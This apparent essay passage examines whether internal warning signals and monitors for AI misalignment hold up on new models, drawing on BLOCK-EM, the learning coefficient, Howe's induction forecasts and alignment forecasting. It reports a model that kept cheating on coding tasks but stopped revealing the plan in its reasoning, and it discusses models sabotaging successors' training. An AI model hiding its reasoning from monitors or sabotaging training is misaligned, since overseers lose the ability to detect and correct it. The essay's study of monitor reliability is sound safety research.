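In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping certain latents from changing during training. They wanted a model to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, such as giving bad financial advice, without becoming harmful elsewhere.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and looked for latents whose activity had shifted. They then steered with the candidates, keeping those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one, and chose 20. Next, they started again from the original model and fine-tuned it with an added penalty:

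total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × penalty

For latents that rise with misalignment, the penalty is the average over the training answers of

Σ max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

where *z* is a latent's current activity and *z*₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text. A latent that has risen from 2 to 5 adds 9, and one that has fallen adds nothing. For latents that fall with misalignment, the penalty counts decreases instead. The number *λ* sets how strongly the penalty counts.

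After one pass through the data without the penalty, 40% of answers on a separate set of test questions were misaligned. That fell to 21% with *λ* at 1,000 and 2.8% at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Setting *λ* to 13,000 gave a better balance. Applying the penalty to the latents found using financial advice then reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad data, while incoherent answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The largest reductions were about 95%.

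The controls make this better evidence of causation than steering alone. Blocking 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, so the penalty doesn't work just by interfering with training. Blocking the 20 latents that had shifted most, without testing them by steering, reduced misalignment only partly. Many of the biggest changes were therefore signs or by-products rather than causes, and steering helped pick out the latents that mattered during training. No single latent was decisive, as misalignment dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked about 13 or more.

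With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. A model trained on financial advice for two passes with *λ* at 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, while the penalty stayed close to zero throughout.

This clearly fails Prentice's last condition. In the original model, the 20 latents were at their normal levels and no answers were misaligned. In the retrained model, the latents had hardly moved in the harmful direction, as far as the penalty could measure, yet almost a third of answers were misaligned. However, the researchers calculated the penalty on the training answers, so the latents could have moved further on the test questions even though the penalty was near zero.

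Ustaomeroglu and Qu think the model found other routes to the same behaviour, and their follow-up experiments support this. Misalignment also returned when they froze all the layers after the one with the blocked latents, so those later layers didn't need to change. When they replaced the activations at the layer with the blocked latents with the original model's, word by word as the model wrote, misalignment fell to zero, so the cause was at that layer or before it. They searched there again and found other latents that could cause and reduce misalignment, with about 60% of the effect of the first set. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

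So the latents were a cause of misalignment, but the model could become misaligned without them. Anyone who treated their low activity as proof of safety would have been wrong after the second pass through the data.

### Training against a warning

Training a model to keep a warning signal low can hide a problem without preventing it, even when the signal measures a real cause. Similarly, holding a barometer's needle in place stops people from using it to predict storms but has no effect on the weather.

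Training can lower a signal by removing the harmful behaviour or by changing the model so that the behaviour no longer raises the signal. Either change satisfies the penalty equally well. If the data also reward the harmful behaviour, as they did for Ustaomeroglu and Qu, removing it increases the ordinary loss, while separating it from the signal does not. Longer training provides more opportunity for this separation to occur. Training keeps whatever changes reduce the total loss, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

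Researchers have seen the same thing with signals that people can read. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

Using a signal to discard runs is much less damaging than using it in the loss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor misses 10% of harmful runs and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. Discarding every run with an alarm leaves 10 harmful runs and 882 harmless ones, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the monitor has already missed those 10 runs, so the developer can't count the absence of an alarm as evidence a second time. If the developer also keeps adjusting the training recipe until the alarm stops, the adjustments start to act like a penalty, though a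 much weaker one than a correction at every training step.

A developer who wants both benefits can train against one signal and keep another for monitoring only. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, ordinary tests of the model's answers still revealed the misalignment after the penalty had stopped registering it. A second internal signal is less certain to keep working, because training against the first will suppress both if they measure much the same thing. The developer should therefore repeat the positive control with the penalty in place, by planting the harm, training for at least as long as in the real run, and checking that the second signal still detects the harm.

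## Will a signal found in past models hold for the next one?

Nobody knows yet whether a signal found in past models will hold for the next one, because researchers have rarely tested a signal on models they had not yet trained. Barez and colleagues conclude that early-warning signals need such prospective tests before anyone can consider them reliable. The most careful prospective test so far involved forecasting a harmless ability in very small networks. The forecasting rule held in two new set-ups but failed when the researcher changed how fast the networks learned.

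### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how complex a network's current solution is. It would make a convenient warning signal because researchers can estimate it without knowing which mechanism is forming. So far they have used it only to find when changes occurred in training runs that had already finished.

The coefficient depends on how precisely training has to set the weights. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines it by the volume *V* of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, so does the volume. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

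*V*(*ε*) ≈ *cε*^*λ*

where *c* is a constant and *λ* is the coefficient. The table shows three networks with only two weights, *x* and *y*, whose best setting is zero.

| Loss near the best setting | *λ* | Share of the volume left when *ε* falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² + *y*² | 1 | 1% |
| *x*² (*y* has no effect) | 1/2 | 10% |
| *x*⁴ (*y* has no effect, and *x* matters less) | 1/4 | 32% |

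A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, because fewer weights matter or they need less precision.

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes learning in this theory as a competition between fitting the data and staying simple. With *n* training examples, an idealised learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

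*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *L* is the average loss. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one with a loss of 0.45 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution wins by 569 to 795. With 10,000, the complex one wins by 4,961 to 5,092. The learner switches abruptly at about 7,100 examples.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Changes in its curve coincided with known stages of development, such as the formation of induction heads. But they matched the changes to the stages after training, and according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

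The formula is hard to use for predicting when the switch will come, because researchers would need the loss and coefficient of a solution the network hasn't found yet. The theory also describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible solutions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's link to stages in ordinary training conjectural.

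Other proposed signals have a similar gap. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) looks for signs of grokking in the geometry of the loss, since a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. But *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes a way of dividing the data that reliably prevents grokking, even when the kind of network, the task and the amount of data stay the same. In these runs, several common indicators were not enough to predict grokking. A study that used only the usual division would not have revealed this.

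### Prediction and accommodation

One team might study 20 finished training runs and build a rule that fits them all, while another builds its rule from ten of those runs and correctly predicts the other ten. Both rules fit all 20 runs, but most people would trust the second team more. Philosophers call the first case accommodation and the second prediction, and they disagree about whether the difference should matter.

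Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that successful prediction matters because of overfitting. A sufficiently complicated rule can match every accident of the runs used to build it, and such a rule will usually fail on new runs. The second team's success is good evidence that its rule is not overfitted. Prediction has no special value beyond that. If we could see that the first team had kept its rule simple enough, we would have no reason to trust its rule less than the second team's.

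One way to check is a criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the rule fits, and an extra parameter is worth having only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. But for internal signals, nobody can count the parameters properly, because the researchers' choices of layer, prompts and threshold act as parameters too. A prediction about the next model is useful because it tests the rule without having to reconstruct those choices.

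Neither remedy is enough to show that a signal will hold for a new model. Akaike's criterion assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and so does a prediction about ten more runs of the same model. A rule that holds only for Llama will still predict new Llama runs well.

### Early attempts at forecasting

In 2023, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether developers could predict which training texts a large model would memorise. This matters when the texts contain private information. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. To predict what a 12-billion-parameter model would memorise, they used smaller models or its own early checkpoints.

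| Used for the prediction | Predictions that were right | Memorised texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Model with 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Model with 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| The 12-billion model after 16% of training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| The same model after 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| The same model after 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model had memorised a text, the large one almost always had too. But the smallest model missed four-fifths of the texts that the large one memorised, so its failure to memorise a text was little evidence that the large one wouldn't. Biderman and colleagues considered the results largely negative, because identifying a large share of the memorised texts took most of the compute of the full run.

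Every model in the study already existed, so the test was retrospective. The rule had hardly any adjustable parts, though, which left little room for overfitting. The rule used only the models' outputs.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made predictions about induction in networks that had not yet been trained. Induction is the copying of earlier sequences, which Olsson and colleagues had studied. Ordinary transformers need an attention head that looks at the previous word before they can form induction heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and raised an alarm when the score for this precursor reached 0.10.

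Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. An alarm based on training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. This comparison is fairer than most because the hindsight threshold favors the simpler method.

Before training new networks, Howe set the prediction that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all ten wider networks trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Six control runs, in which the network couldn't learn induction, produced no false alarms.

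Another of Howe's signals shows why the new runs were necessary. On existing grokking runs, a measure of the network's internal structure had given 34,200 steps of warning. In a registered test on new runs, it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own changes to the training.

The study has limits. Howe is the sole author of the preprint, the networks are tiny, and induction is harmless. Howe also registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an independent body.

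### Could the test have failed?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. The same test can be severe for one claim and weak for another. Howe's final rules raised no false alarms in 33 control runs across all the experiments. If the true false positive rate were 20%, the chance of that result would be less than 0.1%, so the runs were a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 20%. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 18%, so they were a weak test of the claim that the rate is below 5%.

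Having many controls doesn't make a test severe if they are all easy. In Howe's first language, the next word depended only on the current one, except in the repeated passages. A head that looks at the previous word would not have helped a network trained without repetition, so the network never formed this precursor and could not set off the alarm.

Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous word always helps to predict the next. The alarm went off falsely in all ten control runs. A stricter rule, which Howe had also registered, required both the precursor in the activations and an early improvement in copying behaviour. It raised no false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that learned induction.

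By Mayo's standard, testing a monitor on a new model supports a general claim only if the monitor could plausibly have failed on that model. Another model of the same size from the same family is a weak test, and one with a different design or training method is a stronger test.

### Which pattern to carry forward

Even a severe test leaves open which pattern it has confirmed. Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people have examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and they have not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports two conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, that they will be green and that they will be blue.

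Goodman answered that we should generalize using terms with a long record of successful predictions, such as "green". Researchers studying activations have few such terms. Their results might apply to all language models, to all transformers, or only to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the existing evidence may fit all three possibilities.

In Howe's results, two rules fitted the first 30 networks. One puts induction 975 steps after the alarm, and the other puts it at 1.19 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,400, the rules nearly agree, predicting induction at steps 6,375 and 6,426. For an alarm at step 12,000, they predict steps 12,975 and 14,280, which are 1,305 steps apart.

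When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the gap between alarm and induction more than doubled, so the fixed interval no longer worked. The proportional rule fitted all 80 suitable runs, but Howe had found it after the fact, so it needed a separate test. Howe fixed a range for induction of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and trained five networks at a new learning rate. Induction fell within the range in all five. A rule that was right only 55% of the time would still get all five right in about one such test in 20.

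Knowing why a signal works helps us judge whether it will hold for the next model. Induction heads depend on the precursor, so it should come first in larger models too. Howe found that it did in public checkpoints from three model families. Networks with the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues used would be an exception, since they can form induction heads without this precursor.

### Choosing a comparison group

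A developer's estimate of how often the monitor will miss harm in a new model depends on which earlier models the new one is grouped with. John Venn described this reference class problem in the nineteenth century, using the example of a man's life expectancy when he belongs to several groups with different death rates. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major theory of probability, not just those that define probability as a frequency. He proposed that we treat probabilities as relative to a stated condition from the start.

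A monitor therefore has no single miss rate. It has one rate for 14-billion-parameter models, another for models from the same company, and another for models trained in the same way. Size alone may be a poor guide, since the trait-space monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint in one new 14-billion-parameter model and none in another. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the new model, which has no record.

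Testing more runs of one model doesn't show whether a signal will hold for the next model. A monitor that worked on five out of five new models could still fail on 45% of models of the same kind, no matter how many times researchers ran each one. A frontier model may not be of that kind, since developers build it to do things earlier models couldn't.

Runs of the same model can differ too. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights and the order and grouping of the data. Average accuracy was similar across most runs of each size, and the models began to give better-than-random answers at about the same training step.

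Two of the 50 runs were clear exceptions, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in loss. A researcher who had picked three of the ten largest runs at random would have had a 47% chance of missing both.

Similar averages also hid many differences in individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's *κ*, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

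Agreement between models, corrected for chance, settled at about 0.5. At that level, two models choosing among four equally common answers pick the same one about 62% of the time. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that agreement is less reliable for rare words than for common ones. Harmful answers are usually rare too, so stable average accuracy is weak evidence that harmful answers will be equally stable.

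Internal signals pose a problem that behavioural tests don't, because two models may represent the same property along different directions. Barez and colleagues note that a probe can degrade even between checkpoints of one training run. Researchers therefore have to use the same method to find the direction again in each new model, and the test then covers that method as well as the signal.

### Forecasts before fine-tuning

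Researchers have also tried to predict misalignment before fine-tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to predict a model's alignment score on each evaluation question from how strongly its activations before fine-tuning pointed along 150 random directions.

The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation between questions, so its typical error was 12% to 31% smaller than that of guessing the average score every time. But the researchers fitted the regression to some of the fine-tuned model's scores and predicted the rest. It therefore indicates which questions a fine-tuned, partly tested model will answer badly, not whether the next model will become misaligned. All the models also came from the Qwen 2.5 family.

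Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, addressed the harder problem using the training data. Their benchmark combines 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will increase the misbehaviour more than harmless fine-tuning would.

The researchers' own forecaster combines four numbers in a simple statistical model. Two are ratings from an AI system that reads the data, one for how strongly the data encourage this misbehaviour and one for how strongly they encourage misbehaviour in general. The other two are how often the misbehaviour appeared in earlier runs and how often the model already showed it. The researchers developed the forecaster on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with new datasets.

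The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast. The forecaster also beat language models that had seen how weaker models behaved after fine-tuning on the same data, so weaker models' outcomes alone were not the best guide to how a stronger model would behave.

Chen and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

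Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the misbehaviour increased and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases, so always predicting 22% would score 0.17. The forecaster scored 0.134. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the forecaster, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

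This only simulates forecasting, because the researchers had already fine-tuned all 17 models. They also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. Even so, if reading the data gives a useful forecast before training starts, an internal signal that appears during training has to improve on that forecast.

### Harms that have never happened

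Some of the harms that worry developers most, such as a model secretly corrupting the training of its successor, have no publicly known cases. With only harmless runs to test on, researchers can measure how often a monitor raises false alarms but not how often it would miss the harm. Planting the behaviour on purpose helps only if the planted version resembles the real one.

Researchers could also test whether a signal calibrated on some known harms detects others. They could calibrate a monitor on deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, test it on sabotage, then repeat the test leaving out each of the other harms in turn. Chen and colleagues suggest such a test for their forecaster. If a monitor detects most of the harms it wasn't calibrated on, that is some reason to expect it to detect a new one, although the new harm may be unlike any of those tested.

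Engineers face the same problem with rare accidents, and they often estimate the chance of one by dividing it into steps. In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen used this method to estimate that a reactor core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. A 1978 review found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in 1979. But the study had correctly drawn attention to small leaks and human error, which both contributed to that accident.

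To sabotage its successor, a model would have to get access to the training code, make a harmful change, and hide it. Researchers can study each step separately. A signal that predicts hidden code changes would be useful evidence about that kind of sabotage, but it couldn't provide a trustworthy probability that a model would complete all three steps.

If a model already has a tiny probability of the harmful behaviour, researchers may be able to predict how likely it is to appear under wider use. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and others (2025), who estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query in a small sample. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries, including for help with dangerous chemistry. The method makes forecasts only for the present model,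 so it would not warn of a change in the next one.

### A prospective test that would count

The insurer from the first section has an alarm that goes off when a model's honesty reading falls by more than 2 units. Its engineers want to know whether the alarm will work on next year's model. The table lists what they would need to decide before training that model.

| Part of the test | What the engineers fix | What this prevents |
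|---|---|---|
| Signal | The recipe for finding the honesty direction, including the prompts and how to choose the layer | Searching the new model for a direction that works |
| Threshold | A fall larger than in 99% of harmless runs, estimated on separate runs of the new model | Moving the alarm after seeing the results |
| Prediction | The probability, stated at step 30 of each run, that false answers will pass 5% by step 80 | Counting any later harm as a success |
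| Behavioural baseline | A forecast from 200 sampled answers at the same step | Crediting activations with what the outputs already reveal |
| Benign runs | Matched harmless letters, and letters that change the honesty reading without causing false answers | Passing because the controls are too easy |
| Scoring | The Brier score, and the margin by which the alarm must beat the baseline | Choosing whichever measure looks best |

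The threshold can't stay at 2 units, because a unit may mean something different in another model. The row of benign runs may be the most valuable. For example, the insurer could include letters in which an actor plays a dishonest salesman, as a counterpart to Howe's second language.

The Brier score suits this test because forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the engineers believe that the probability of harm is *p* but report *q*, they expect a score of

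*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so it is lowest when *q* equals *p*. AUROC doesn't have this property, because doubling or halving every forecast leaves it unchanged.

Suppose ten of 40 test runs turn harmful. The alarm goes off in ten runs, and the engineers give each of those a 90% chance of turning harmful. Eight do. They give each of the other 30 a 5% chance, and two turn harmful. Their Brier score is 0.089. The forecast from sampled answers gives ten runs a 70% chance, and seven turn harmful. It gives the other 30 a 10% chance, and three turn harmful. Its score is 0.120. A constant forecast of 25% would score 0.188. The forecast from sampled answers therefore achieves most of the improvement over the constant forecast without using activations, and the insurer has to decide whether the rest is worth the cost.

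All 40 runs must continue to step 80, whether or not the alarm goes off. The result would apply to only one new model. To support a claim about future models in general, the engineers would have to repeat the test on several new models without changing the recipe between tests.

### Five phases of evidence

Medical researchers have a standard sequence for developing tests that detect disease early. In 2001 the biostatistician Margaret Pepe and her colleagues divided the development of cancer markers into five phases, each answering a question that the previous one leaves open.

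| Phase | Cancer markers | Equivalent for AI models | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Compare tumours with healthy tissue | Compare harmful models with harmless ones | OpenAI's search for the toxic persona latent |
| 2. Validation | Check that a test detects established cancer | Check that a signal detects models that are already harmful | The toxic persona latent and the sleeper-agent detector |
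| 3. Looking back | Test stored samples taken before diagnosis | Test saved checkpoints from before the harm | The trait-space monitor, whose alarms mostly came with the harm |
| 4. Prospective screening | Screen people and investigate positive results | Monitor new runs and investigate alarms | No published test of advance warning for a harm; Howe's forecasts come closest |
| 5. Benefit | Find out whether screening reduces deaths | Find out whether monitoring reduces harm | None |

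Howe's tests fall short of phase 4 even for induction, because nobody investigated the alarms or acted on them. The alignment forecasts made from training data resemble phase 3, because the outcomes already existed. A signal can succeed in phase 4 and still fail in phase 5, as happened with the neuroblastoma test, which found many tumours but did not reduce deaths.

AI researchers can move through the early phases much faster than doctors, who may wait years for people in a study to develop cancer. But a cancer marker that works in today's patients will probably still work in the next decade's, while AI developers can't assume that a signal found in one model will hold in the next, so they would have to repeat phases 2 and 3 for each new model. A developer could keep a fixed collection of harmful and harmless datasets, fine-tune copies of every new model on them, and use the monitor in real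 training only if the monitor passes this test.
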